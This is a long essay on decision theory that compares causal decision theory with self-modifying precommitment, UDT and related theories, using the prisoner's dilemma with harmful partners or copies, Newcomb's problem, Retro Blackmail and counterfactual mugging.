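The 2013 commenter asked for a well-defined meaning of "cooperate". One candidate is any arrangement that gives both agents more final utility than mutual defection. At *h* = 0.5, the ordinary cooperative acts qualify. At *h* = 2 they don't, and neither does any other pair of definite acts, because the only outcome you prefer to mutual defection is the one in which she gets nothing.

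Randomised terms can still qualify. If she always cooperates and you cooperate half the time, you average 4 units and she averages 1.5. At *h* = 2, your final utility is then 1, compared with −1 under mutual defection, even though she has half a unit more to spend on harming you. Such terms exist at every harm rate, because they can give her barely more than 1 unit while you get about 4.3, so that you are much richer and suffer hardly any extra harm.

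This definition identifies the right arrangements but makes the commitment much harder to follow. "Cooperate" no longer means a single act, and the agents have to choose among many terms, as in the bargaining problem that Tennenholtz's folk theorem raises. They also have to agree about the harm. If you estimate your harm rate at 1.1 and she estimates it at 0.9, you will defect because you think the ordinary acts don't qualify, while she will cooperate because she thinks they do. Exact copies with identical inputs would at least make the same estimate.

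### Restricting how she uses her gains

The commitment could instead cover what happens after the game, for example "I will cooperate with everyone who shares this precommitment, and I will not use what I gain to harm them". If you both keep this promise, mutual cooperation gives you a final utility of 3, however much damage she could have done.

Whether she accepts the clause depends on how much she values harming you compared with spending on herself. Suppose a unit spent on harm is worth *s* to her and a unit spent on herself is worth 1. If *s* is below 1, she would have spent everything on herself anyway, so she loses nothing by accepting. If *s* is above 1, accepting gives her three units to spend on herself, worth 3. When *h* exceeds 1 and the alternative is mutual defection, refusing leaves her one unit to spend on harm, worth *s*, so she accepts only if *s* is below 3.

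When *h* is below 1, you would rather cooperate without the clause than have both of you defect. If she knows this, she can refuse the clause and still expect three units to use for harm, worth 3*s*. She then accepts only if *s* is below 1, in which case you didn't need the clause. To get more from her, you would have to make a credible threat to defect.

A partner with *s* above 3 will refuse a total ban but may accept a partial one. You could let her spend one unit on harm, as she would after mutual defection, provided that she spends the other two on herself. This is worth *s* + 2 to her instead of *s*, so she gains 2 no matter how much she enjoys harming you. You also gain 2, because you get 3 − *h* instead of 1 − *h*.

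You can usually bargain her down further. She needs an allowance of only (*s* − 3)/(*s* − 1) units of harm to do as well as under mutual defection. That is a third of a unit at *s* = 4, half a unit at *s* = 5, and always less than one. You could also get a total ban in exchange for giving her a larger share. At *s* = 4, she would be no worse off than under mutual defection if she got 4 units to spend on herself and you got 1.5. You would lose 1.5 compared with equal terms, whereas you would lose *h*/3 by allowing a third of a unit of harm. The allowance is better for you unless *h* is above 4.5.

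A partner who is more eager to hurt you can therefore hold out for better terms. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* mentions a similar risk, that competitors may offer worse deals to AI systems they perceive as less spiteful. A partner also has a reason to exaggerate her hostility, since you can't easily tell an *s* of 2 from an *s* of 5.

Two groups that work against each other can both gain from such a clause. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should "cancel" some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. If a dollar spent by either side undoes a dollar spent by the other, *h* is 1. Doubling both budgets would then achieve nothing for either side, so both do better by spending the money on the shared cause.

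The clause is much harder to enforce than the original commitment, which fixes a single act. After the game, a partner with *s* above 1 holds three units and would rather spend them on harming you. The clause must therefore cover everything she could do to you for as long as she has the means. It must also limit the total harm she does. If it only restricts how she spends her winnings, she can pay her rent with them and use the money she would have spent on rent against you.

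PrudentBot searches only for proofs about what the other program does in the game. Proving that a program will never harm you after the game is much harder, and no procedure can do it for every program. A partner who wanted your trust could make her program simple enough for you to verify.

Cooperating can be worthwhile even if you aren't certain the clause will hold. If it fails with probability *f*, cooperating together is worth 3 − 3*fh*, compared with 1 − *h* for mutual defection. Cooperating is better if *f* is below (2 + *h*)/(3*h*), which is two thirds at *h* = 2 and stays above one third however high *h* is. The threshold is this high because mutual defection also leaves her a unit to use against you. This assumes that she keeps the other half of her promise and cooperates in the game, and *f* has to include the chance that she faked the clause.

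### A partner who wants only your loss

The partial ban worked because she had some use for the two units she kept. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) describes a player who would have no use for them. It defines a spiteful player's utility as a weighted difference between its own profit and its competitors' profits. If the weight on its own profit is zero, the player is malicious, such as someone jamming a network, and its only goal is to reduce what others get. You can't compensate such a player for not harming others, because it doesn't value anything else.

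If your partner's only aim is to make you worse off, her utility is the exact negative of yours, so anything that benefits you harms her. No agreement can then leave both of you better off than mutual defection, whether it specifies definite acts, a lottery or a restriction on how she uses her gains.

You can still use her attitude to the original shared commitment to decide whether to join it. If *h* is below 1, you would gain from mutual cooperation, so she prefers mutual defection. She prefers mutual cooperation only if *h* is above 1, because her three units would then hurt you more than your own three would help you. So if she understands the game and is eager to join, you should refuse.

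For Oesterheld, cooperation requires gains from compromise. In his example, two monarchs in separate universes each have a hundred tons of steel. The queen wants only paperclips and the king wants only staples. Each ton that one of them uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to their own, so they have nothing to gain from trade, although neither wishes the other harm.

Oesterheld expects such zero-sum cases to be rare, because most resources suit one goal better than another and many goals are compatible. These reasons don't apply to a purely malicious partner, since your success is by definition her failure. But such partners may also be rare. He remarks that even for most human sadists, sadism is probably not the only goal, and any other goal gives you something to offer.

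In Oesterheld's own example of cooperation among sadists, the victim is outside the group. Twenty pure sadists who reason alike play a donation game whose prizes are hours in which to torture a slave. Oesterheld says cooperating is rational for them because it gets each of them more hours, even though the moral choice would be to defect. A decision theory serves whatever goals an agent has. The sadists don't harm one another, so their harm rates are zero and the shared commitment would work well between them.

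If you care about the slave, though, your own harm rate for a sadistic partner is above zero even if she would never harm you directly, because the rate has to include harm to anyone you care about.

### Excluding partners by their values

Excluding hostile agents from a commitment to cooperate takes careful wording, though it looks simpler than negotiating over what they may do. Suppose the commitment says to cooperate with everyone who shares it "unless they would harm me", and that you and a harmful partner both adopt it. You defect because she would harm you, while she cooperates because you wouldn't harm her. She gets nothing, so a harmful agent who foresees this won't adopt the commitment. If the exception reads "unless either of us would harm the other", you both defect, which at least treats the two of you alike.

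Hostile values are also a poor measure of harm. A partner's harm rate is zero if she hates you but can't reach you, and it may be high if her projects happen to destroy yours, even without any ill will. Spite also isn't always directed at everyone. In *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017), a player gives a separate weight to each other player's payoff, so she can be spiteful towards one, altruistic towards another and neutral towards a third. You may therefore learn little about how a partner will treat you from her kindness to others.

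Some partners would harm you only in retaliation for defecting, so they would do no harm if you cooperated. Refusing to cooperate with them because they are vengeful would bring about the harm you wanted to avoid. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open the similar question of what kinds of punishment would avoid reinforcing vengefulness in AI systems without making them incapable of deterrence.

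Oesterheld warns against strict exclusions for another reason. His cooperators can't observe one another, and each takes its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. He thinks they can safely exclude agents who never cooperate on the basis of such evidence, since that never excludes a fellow cooperator. Stricter rules are risky because if you look for rules that benefit you at other cooperators' expense, you have reason to believe they are doing the same to you.

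He also argues that cooperators should take account of every preference that guides an agent's actions, moral or not. Taken literally, this would include spite. He proposes a compromise in which all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights, a unit your partner spends on herself adds 1 to the sum, and a unit she spends on harm adds *s* − *h*. Under the compromise, she would therefore have to harm you whenever *s* is above 1 + *h*.

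That calculation puts her pleasure and your pain on a common scale, but Oesterheld concedes that utilities have no natural one. He also thinks a compromise should give everyone the same expected gains. If *h* is above 1 and the compromise lets your partner spend all her gains on harm, you do worse than under mutual defection, so you have no reason to join.

His warning therefore applies to refusing partners merely because you dislike their values. If you do that, you lose 2(1 − *h*) each time *h* is below 1, and you give agents who reason as you do grounds to refuse you. The warning doesn't apply to refusing agreements that would leave you worse off than mutual defection, because you could have no reason to accept them.

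### Recalculating or naming the exception in advance

A UDT agent can handle this case without the footnote. When its partner's output is linked to its own, it compares 3 − 3*h* with 1 − *h* and defects if *h* is above 1. Its policy can also depend on signs that a partner is dangerous.

An agent bound by the original sentence cooperates even with a harmful partner. The commenter was probably right that agents with any decision theory would want to avoid helping such a partner, but on Friday only an agent whose commitment contains the exception can act on that wish. A CDT agent should therefore include the exception on Monday. When the exception switches both agents from cooperating to defecting, it saves the agent 2(*h* − 1) for each harmful partner it meets.

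To precommit well, the agent must foresee what will matter. It might exclude partners who would harm it but forget those who would harm its friends, or it might write "defect if *h* is above 1" and then meet a partner willing to accept a no-harm clause. A rule based on final utility would cover these cases, but following it would require much of the calculation that a simple precommitment was meant to avoid.

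Despite its flexibility, a UDT agent has to estimate *h* from the same evidence, so a partner who hides her plans can fool it too. It also can't assume that a harmful partner will choose as it does just because she uses the same decision theory. At *h* = 2, she prefers mutual cooperation and the agent prefers mutual defection, so the same theory can lead them to act differently.

An exception that depends on judgment also causes false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of committed partners are harmful with *h* = 2, and you always detect them. The exception saves you 2 each time you meet a harmful partner, but you lose 2 whenever either of you mistakes a harmless partner for a harmful one and you both defect. You gain from the exception only if this happens in fewer than about 5.3 percent of meetings between harmless partners. Above that rate, you would do better to keep the original sentence.

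## Copies and predictions that a later commitment cannot reach

The shared commitment can influence only what happens after the agent makes it, and the main reply to the 2013 comment was about this limit. A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday can stop updating and keep choosing by what looked best on Monday, whatever it learns later. But it has no motive to "un-update", or choose by what would have looked best before Monday, because a rewrite on Monday can't change anything earlier. A UDT agent has no such cutoff, because it also considers runs of its decision procedure that have already finished.

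### Newcomb's problem with a dated prediction

The reply used Newcomb's problem as its example, in which Omega puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a transparent box containing $1,000. In this version, Omega predicts by reading the agent's program and is never wrong. The agent can rewrite itself on Monday and chooses on Friday. Omega reads the program either on Sunday, before the agent can rewrite itself, or on Tuesday, after it has had the chance.

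If Omega will read the agent's code on Tuesday, rewriting the code before then helps cause the prediction, so the agent commits to taking one box and gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* notes that even causal decision theorists agree that the agent should commit in advance.

If Omega read the agent's program on Sunday, the box is already full or empty on Monday. If the agent gives probability *b* to its being full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*b*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. So the agent commits on Monday to taking both boxes whenever the prediction was based on its earlier program. Omega foresaw on Sunday that the program would rewrite itself this way, so it left the box empty.

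| Omega reads the program | CDT agent that never commits | CDT agent that commits on Monday | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| On Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The version of the program that Omega reads matters more than when it predicts. If Omega saves the program on Sunday and analyses the saved file on Thursday, the rewrite still does not affect the result.

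An agent that doesn't know which version Omega used can do better than one that does. If it assigns probability *t* to Omega having used the rewritten version, committing to one box changes its expected payoff by $1,000,000*t* − $1,000, so it commits if *t* is above one in a thousand. If Omega in fact read the program on Sunday, it still foresaw this commitment and filled the box.

The UDT agent takes one box in both cases because Omega's prediction and its own choice are outputs of the same decision procedure. This doesn't require it to change the past. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares denies that he personally can control the past, but thinks his decision procedure can control the future that follows each of its runs. One of those runs was part of Omega's analysis on Sunday, before Omega filled the box.

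This works only if the old prediction was about the present choice. A commenter under Mitchell Porter's LessWrong post *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* imagined Omega rewarding agents that were one-boxers a year ago. An agent that used to take both boxes and has since changed can't earn this reward, because the reward doesn't depend on what it does now. The agent should take both boxes, and a UDT agent that understood the rules would too.

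### What a causal agent turns itself into

The agent produced by Monday's rewrite is called Son-of-CDT. It follows the general rule Oesterheld describes, doing whatever it would have committed to at the time of the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein arrive at the same agent without using the name. A commenter on *Can you control the past* says the problem is that the resulting theory still ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite.

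Arbital's *Son of CDT* places this agent between CDT and UDT. The agent acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its choices, but only if they are causal consequences of its creation. Any agents it builds will use the same cutoff date, so a program it writes ten years later will still take both boxes if Omega based its prediction on the Sunday version.

Porter asked in his post whether CDT with self-modification is all an agent needs. He regarded Newcomb's problem as an exceptional situation with an artificial incentive to abandon CDT, and thought an agent able to rewrite itself could deal with most such situations. One commenter answered "No", because no amount of self-modification would lead a CDT agent to give up the cutoff. The discussion also cited the philosopher Eric Barnes, who concluded in 1997 that taking both boxes is the rational action, but that rational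 agents will usually take one because they have rationally adopted the disposition to do so. Barnes's conclusion fits an agent that adopts the disposition before the prediction.

Another case from the discussion is a CDT agent that meets Omega without ever having thought about such problems. Even if it notices that agents who turn themselves into one-boxers end up richer, that correlation gives it no reason to do the same. Becoming a one-boxer would raise its payoff from later predictions but wouldn't affect the one Omega has already made.

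A CDT agent includes the cutoff because it treats the contents of the box as fixed, so it expects the cutoff to gain it $1,000. But if Omega read the program on Sunday and foresaw the rewrite, the cutoff costs the agent $999,000, because it would have found the million if it had become a UDT agent without the cutoff.

The agent can write such an exception only if it can rewrite itself precisely enough. Suppose it must either stay as it is or become a UDT agent. By its own calculation, becoming a UDT agent loses $1,000 on each old prediction and gains $999,000 on each new one, so it will make the change if it expects fewer than 999 old predictions for every new one. Omega will have foreseen that as well, so the agent will get the million in the old cases too. As with the lopsided commitment, an agent that can rewrite itself more freely may end up with less money.

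### Copies that separated before either could commit

Now suppose someone copies the agent on Sunday, and the two instances play the prisoner's dilemma on Friday without contact in between. If they use CDT, they are in the same position on Monday as the agent that waited until after the copying, so neither commits to cooperating and each gets 1.

Soares and Fallenstein say the copying changes the agent's "optimization target", which combines its preferences with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's preferences stay the same, but its target changes as it recalculates what it can still influence.

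An instance that missed its chance will still bind itself on Monday to cooperate with any later copies of itself. If someone then copies both instances on Tuesday, four agents will be running the same program. Each will cooperate with the agent it separated from on Tuesday and defect against the two on the other side of Sunday's split. UDT agents in this position would all cooperate with one another, since the same procedure determines all four choices.

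Soares and Fallenstein accept that CDT gives the right advice to an outsider who can edit one copy after the copying. She should make it defect, because nobody is making a matching edit to the other copy. But when an instance edits itself, its twin reaches the same decision and makes the same edit. CDT wrongly treats the instance's own edit as if it came from an outsider. In sealed rooms, each instance loses 2 units as a result, though instances that can read each other may recover the loss by adopting visible commitments after the copying.

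### Retro Blackmail

Unlike the dilemma between copies, Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem includes someone who sets out to exploit the cutoff. It builds on a simpler problem, Counterfactual Blackmail, in which a wealthy AI system trades on the stock market and an honest researcher has its source code. The researcher can predict perfectly what the system will do and has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is deployed, the system has a day to prevent the damage by paying $100 million. Because the researcher would also lose money if the system didn't pay, the researcher deploys the virus only after becoming sure that it will.

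A CDT agent that finds the virus already in place pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher knows this and so deploys the virus. A CDT agent that expects someone to steal its code next week would pay for a chance to commit to refusing such demands, because the thief would then read the commitment and leave the agent alone.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher acquires the agent's original source code. The agent knows the situation and can rewrite itself afterward, before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher takes this opportunity into account.

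This timing makes it look as though the agent simply acts too late. But Soares and Fallenstein say that it would refuse to commit even if it had the opportunity before the researcher got the code. The result depends on which version the researcher will read:

- If the researcher will read the rewritten version, a CDT agent commits to refusing.
- If the researcher will read the original version, the agent declines to commit, whether its chance comes before or after the researcher obtains the file.

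Let *u* be the probability the real agent assigns to the original program declining to commit when the researcher analyses it. If the original declines, the researcher expects payment and deploys the virus. The real agent then loses $150 million if it has committed and $100 million if it hasn't. If the original commits, there is no virus and the agent loses nothing either way. By this calculation, committing has an expected cost of $50*u* million and never gains the agent anything, so it declines.

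If *u* is 1, the agent would even pay to avoid the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein give a figure of $49 million, since that plus $100 million for the blackmailer is still less than $150 million. If *u* is 0, the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to commit even when it is certain that the original would.

A UDT agent reasons that the original program, faced with the same decision, will reach the same conclusion. If that conclusion is to commit, the researcher never deploys the virus and the agent loses nothing, whereas declining to commit loses it $100 million. The agent therefore commits, or refuses to pay without having made a commitment.

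Choosing policies instead of acts isn't enough to produce this result. The agent must also use UDT's other idea, that choosing an output determines that output wherever the same computation runs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant of CDT that chooses the best policy in advance but still evaluates it by its causal effects. This variant refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail, but it pays in Retro Blackmail because the researcher's analysis of the original code isn't an effect of the policy.

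A CDT agent might still escape if it could be the instance the researcher is running, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem. Suppose it assigns this a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's money. If it is the simulated instance, committing stops the researcher and saves the real agent between $100 million and $150 million. If it is the real agent, committing costs at most $50 million. On average, committing gains at least $25 million, so the agent commits.

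This escape fails if the researcher can work out what the program does without running it, because then there is no simulated instance that the agent could be. It also fails if the simulated instance wants money only for itself. Commenters on Porter's post added that, in Newcomb's problem, Omega could give the simulated agent a different utility function while leaving its decision algorithm unchanged.

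The same weakness can affect ordinary bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose a powerful agent studies a CDT agent's original program and commits to refusing any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent could build a successor that never offers more than $5, but it believes the demand is already fixed and such a successor would get nothing. So it builds one that offers $9.99. The powerful agent made its demand because it predicted this response.

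Son-of-CDT can defend itself by hiding its origins, which it can do by ordinary causal means, because the powerful agent has to know that it descends from a CDT agent. If the powerful agent can see only the current program, Son-of-CDT will look stubborn and can bargain accordingly. This defence fails in Retro Blackmail because the researcher already has the original code.

### Committing at the beginning of time

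One proposed fix is to move the cutoff back to before the universe began. An agent would always do what a CDT agent would have wanted to commit to at that point, if it could have committed without giving anything up.

A commitment from the beginning of time gives the same answers as UDT in all the cases so far. It comes before Omega's reading on Sunday, so the agent takes one box, and before the copying, so both instances inherit it and cooperate. It also comes before the original source code in Retro Blackmail, so the researcher finds a program that will refuse to pay.

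A pure CDT agent would never adopt the patch, because it would have to do so on a particular date. If it adopted the patch on Monday, then by its own reasoning, following the rule in cases that began earlier would mean giving up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem or $50 million in Retro Blackmail for nothing. The patch is more useful to people, who were never pure CDT agents and can make this kind of "great commitment" even though CDT doesn't recommend it. Programmers could also build the rule into an agent from the start.

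Soares replied that the proposal works only when the logical link between two decisions comes from an earlier event that caused both. It often does. The proposer imagined two AI systems in different galaxies that each read the same instructions and build identical beings, who then play a prisoner's dilemma. There was never a time when one of these beings could have committed for both. But the instructions caused both beings to exist, so a commitment made before anyone wrote them would affect both.

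### Two agents with no common past

Soares's counterexample removes the common cause. Shortly after the universe begins, two alien species each build an AI system, so far apart that no signal could have passed between them. Each system spreads through its own region until the two meet and have to play a prisoner's dilemma. Their programs happen to be identical.

A CDT agent in this position defects, no matter when it commits. Even at the beginning of time, a commitment by one system would have no causal influence on the other, so the best thing to commit to is defecting. Two CDT agents therefore get 1 each, while two UDT agents cooperate and get 3 each. UDT agents take into account every place where their decision procedure runs, regardless of how it came to be running there.

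The proposer of the patch first thought defecting was right here, but agreed that the systems should cooperate if they had inspected each other's programs and found them identical. This is a large concession, because the patch doesn't produce that result. An agent that follows the patch and learns that the programs match still does what it would have committed to before time began, which is to defect.

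Without an inspection, a UDT agent may also defect. Let *i* be the probability it gives to the other program being identical to its own, and suppose that a different program cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is better if *i* is above (1 + *p*)/(3 + *p*), which is one third if a different program always defects and one half if it always cooperates. Two programs written independently will almost never match exactly, so the agent needs strong evidence of a match before *i* gets close to those values.

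Getting that evidence may also help the CDT agents. If each system can read the other and still has time to rewrite itself, both have a reason to adopt a visible commitment. The theories still differ when the systems can no longer rewrite themselves, or when they learn of the match from a third party and neither can see what the other does next.

Soares offered the example as a test of the theory, not as a likely event. A more realistic case would involve programs that are similar but not identical, and nobody has a good account of how strongly their choices are linked. The proposer guessed that the link between the choices of any two people alive today is negligible. Soares agreed that this part of the problem is open.

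UDT's success here also assumes an idealised version of the theory, since nobody has fully formalised the logical counterfactuals it relies on. One attempt, proof-based UDT, searches for proofs of what would follow from each of its possible acts. Soares accepted that this version goes wrong in a game where two players choose numbers between 0 and 10 and their payouts depend on their own number and the total. A human can choose 9 and rely on the agent to predict this and settle for 1. Soares said that most people agree on how an ideal agent should reason, and that the difficulty is writing an algorithm that reasons that way.

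### A coin toss whose result you already know

In Retro Blackmail and the prisoner's dilemmas, a CDT agent fails because it overlooks a link between two computations. Counterfactual mugging tests the other part of UDT, which is that the agent does not update on what it has seen.

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying just loses you $100.

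Nesov says that if you had known about the deal in advance, you could have contracted to pay a third party $1,000 if you refused Omega's request. But you first hear of the game after the toss, and by the time you know the rules you also know the result, so you never get a chance to commit in advance to anything about this particular game.

A general commitment can still cover this case. Suppose that on Monday a CDT agent commits to handling situations it hasn't thought of however it would have wanted to commit to handling them that day. It will then pay Omega, even if the coin had already landed by Monday, as long as it didn't know the result when it committed and Omega predicts from the rewritten program. The coin needn't be fair, because the commitment is worth making if the probability of heads is above 1/101, or just under 1 percent.

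If the agent already knows on Monday that the coin came up tails, it sees no gain from committing to pay, so it arranges to refuse. It also refuses if Omega based its prediction on the program the agent ran before committing, since the commitment then can't earn it the $10,000. A UDT agent pays in both cases because it evaluates the policy using a prior in which heads and tails are equally likely.

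This success is harder to interpret than the others. A UDT agent that faces Retro Blackmail keeps $100 million that a CDT agent loses, but a UDT agent that knows the coin came up tails ends up $100 poorer than a CDT agent. Nesov makes the difficulty sharper in a postscript, where he supposes that you will never see Omega again and that the coin is deterministic, so it lands the same way in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe. Hardly any version of you then gets the $10,000, so the only reason to pay comes from an outcome you once thought possible.

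A symmetrical version of the game provides a better argument for the UDT agent's policy. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that cares only about the actual result refuses on both sides and gets nothing. A UDT agent pays on both sides and is $9,900 richer however the coin lands. This shows that ignoring what you have learned can leave you better off for certain, but not that you should pay in Nesov's original game, where only one side of the coin brings a reward.

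UDT also has a starting point, but it is a state of knowledge instead of a date. If an agent's designers include the result of the toss in its prior, the agent will refuse to pay, just as a CDT agent does when it learns the result before it can commit. The beginning-of-time patch likewise requires specifying what the agent knew, as well as when it committed. A hypothetical agent that knew the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe could calculate how a deterministic coin would land and would commit to refusing, while one that didn't know these things would commit to paying.

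The prior also has to include Omega's possible rivals. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a commenter introduced No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *n*) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000*n*. Paying is better if *n* is below about 33 percent. The same calculation applies to a UDT agent and to a CDT agent deciding on Monday whether to commit. The UDT agent keeps No-mega in the calculation even after learning that Omega has appeared.

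### How often the cutoff matters

A defender of precommitment can accept all of these cases and reply that they hardly ever arise. The cutoff harms you only if someone predicted your behaviour from what you were like before you committed, and did so precisely enough to tell whether you would later commit with or without a cutoff. Nobody has yet predicted a person that precisely, so someone who makes a general commitment today loses almost nothing by excluding earlier predictions.

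A predictor can be accurate enough for one-boxers to do better on average without following your reasoning. With $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, Omega only has to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time, whichever choice it is predicting. A commenter under Porter's post argued that if Omega relies on psychological tests from your childhood, you should take both boxes, but if it simulates you perfectly and then adds random errors, you should take one. In the first case, your present choice is evidence about your childhood, but the test didn't run your decision procedure.

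Another commenter objected that if people regularly used this argument to beat Omega, its predictions would stop being accurate. The objection applies to a predictor that stays accurate against people who reason this way, which must somehow be tracking their reasoning. Existing predictions of people, such as those from personality tests, have not had to stay accurate against such reasoning. The defender's reply therefore holds for human beings as things stand.

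Changing this may not require a complete simulation. In his notes, Soares imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who can't work out what you would draw on a sheet of paper but can easily tell whether you will take one box. Omicron's model doesn't contain your whole self, but it might contain the part of you that decides a simple, abstract problem.

The reply is much weaker for software agents, because exact copies of their old versions can survive. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with the original source code can put such an agent in a Newcomb-like situation that began before the agent could commit. They also give a less exotic example, in which an artificial agent faces a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers base that prediction on the code they first wrote, a CDT agent can't influence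 it by committing to cooperate, no matter how soon after starting up it commits.

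## Whether a committed agent still follows causal decision theory

Even when a commitment comes early enough to work, people disagree about whether the agent that keeps it still follows causal decision theory (CDT). The 2013 commenter claimed that precommitment solves the problem "without (really) changing decision theories". This seems right on Monday, when the agent commits for causal reasons. But on Friday the agent violates CDT by cooperating with its copy when defecting would have better causal consequences.

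### A rule with no place for promises

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires or values completely determine what she chooses on any occasion, though not everyone accepts this. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) describes the standard form of a decision rule more exactly. Its inputs are the agent's current credences (degrees of belief), her current utilities and the acts available to her. CDT has this form. A promise made on Monday isn't one of these inputs, so it can affect Friday's choice only by changing one of them.

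Remembering an intention to cooperate doesn't change what a CDT agent chooses, because it prefers to defect however confident it is that its copy will cooperate. So if an agent can still either cooperate or defect on Friday, and it cooperates, it isn't following CDT.

A rewrite can change the third input. If the agent's program can no longer output "defect", cooperating is the only available act, so it trivially has the best consequences of any available act. The committed agent then doesn't violate CDT on Friday, but only because it has no alternative to cooperating.

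A 2024 LessWrong debate concerned the same distinction. It began with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which you are dying in the desert and a driver who predicts people well will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him once you arrive. A CDT agent would have no causal reason to pay after reaching the city, so the driver leaves it behind. The person who started the debate had heard that no new theory was needed, because a CDT agent could just precommit to paying.

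One participant replied that in most cases people can't precommit in the required sense. If you resolve today to do the dishes tomorrow, you still have to decide tomorrow whether to do them, and your resolution is only advice from your past self. Locking your phone in a safe with a timer is a real precommitment, but most choices have no such mechanism. Another participant thought this was a problem for humans, not for CDT with precommitment, since an ideal agent could commit perfectly and people could learn to commit better. The first answered that what people ought to do depends on what they can do.

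An agent that can rewrite its own program doesn't have this human weakness. One LessWrong commenter thought it trivially easy to turn a program for any decision theory into one that also precommits. A simple version for CDT might look like this:

```
CommittedCDT(situation):
    if a stored commitment covers the situation:
        do what the commitment specifies
    else:
        do the available act with the best causal consequences
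```

Whether this program follows CDT depends on how much of it counts as the agent. If the agent is only the last line, it follows CDT, and the stored commitments are part of its surroundings, like the safe with the timer. If the agent is the whole program, its decision rule differs from CDT whenever a commitment requires an act that CDT would reject. The program behaves the same way under either description. Even a UDT agent could be described as a CDT agent that has a stored commitment for every situation and so never runs its last line.

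Whether a committed agent still follows causal decision theory may therefore depend on how much its stored commitments cover. An agent that has only the shared commitment still reasons causally about everything except one kind of game, so it doesn't seem to have really changed its theory. A participant in the 2024 debate proposed a much broader commitment, to act in every decision problem as one would have wished to commit to acting in it, and concluded that FDT reduces to CDT with precommitment, so that if one is the ultimate decision theory, the other is too. Someone else replied that the right set of precommitments for all such problems is logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT.

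These two participants may disagree only about terminology, but the reduction is incomplete because the agent needs some standard for working out what it would have wished to commit to. If it reasons causally from the date of its commitment, it becomes Son-of-CDT, which still takes both boxes when the prediction was based on its earlier program.

### Binding as one more act

Meacham distinguishes two senses in which an agent might be able to bind herself. She might have extra willpower, so that she always carries out the plans she makes. Or she might have extra options, so that at each point she can choose a "binding act" that leads directly to the outcome a whole plan would have produced.

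Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows CDT. She would carry out a plan that agrees with CDT without it, and she can't carry out one that disagrees and still always follow CDT. Binding acts do help her, because she can compare their consequences with those of her other acts. On Monday, "install the shared commitment" and "do nothing" are both ordinary acts, worth 3 and 1 respectively. This comparison is the best reply to the objection that CDT has no place for commitments.

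The distinction may be less sharp for an agent with an iron will. Meacham notes that one could describe her as choosing a binding act when she makes up her mind. But under that description she has the extra option, and the argument about willpower no longer applies to her.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne showed in 2004 how much such options can be worth. In their Satan's Apple case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden and she loses 10.

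Eve reasons about one piece at a time. A single piece can't turn a finite number of accepted pieces into an infinite number, so accepting it makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts every piece and ends up with −9, even though she could see this coming. If she could bind herself to stopping after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999 and stay in the garden.

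Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that Eve isn't irrational, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploitable in some situations. Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

### Whether the possibility of binding excuses a theory

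The 2013 comment's practical claim, that an agent able to rewrite itself can get mutual cooperation with its copies, doesn't need the Binding Principle, because such an agent can actually perform the binding act. But the comment also concludes that no new theory is needed. CDT still recommends that a copy defect if it never had a chance to commit, and treating that result as the agent's bad luck rather than a fault in CDT requires something like the Binding Principle.

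Meacham rejects the principle because adding binding acts creates a different decision problem, and a theory's good advice in that problem doesn't make up for its bad advice in the original. Telling Eve that she would have been fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would have been fine in a different situation.

Meacham compares this with a defence of CDT in the Death in Damascus problem. A man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death, an excellent predictor, has already arranged to meet him in one of them. If the man follows CDT, any reason to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to prefer Damascus, and vice versa, so he can't settle on either. Some defenders of CDT reply that the instability disappears if he can choose at random in a way that Death can't foresee. But being able to do this also raises his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50 percent,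 so he is no longer facing the same problem. Omniscience would help him too, but that doesn't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

Meacham does accept the weaker principle that a bad result isn't a fault in any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't excuse CDT for defecting against an exact copy, because an EDT agent cooperates on Friday without any preparation.

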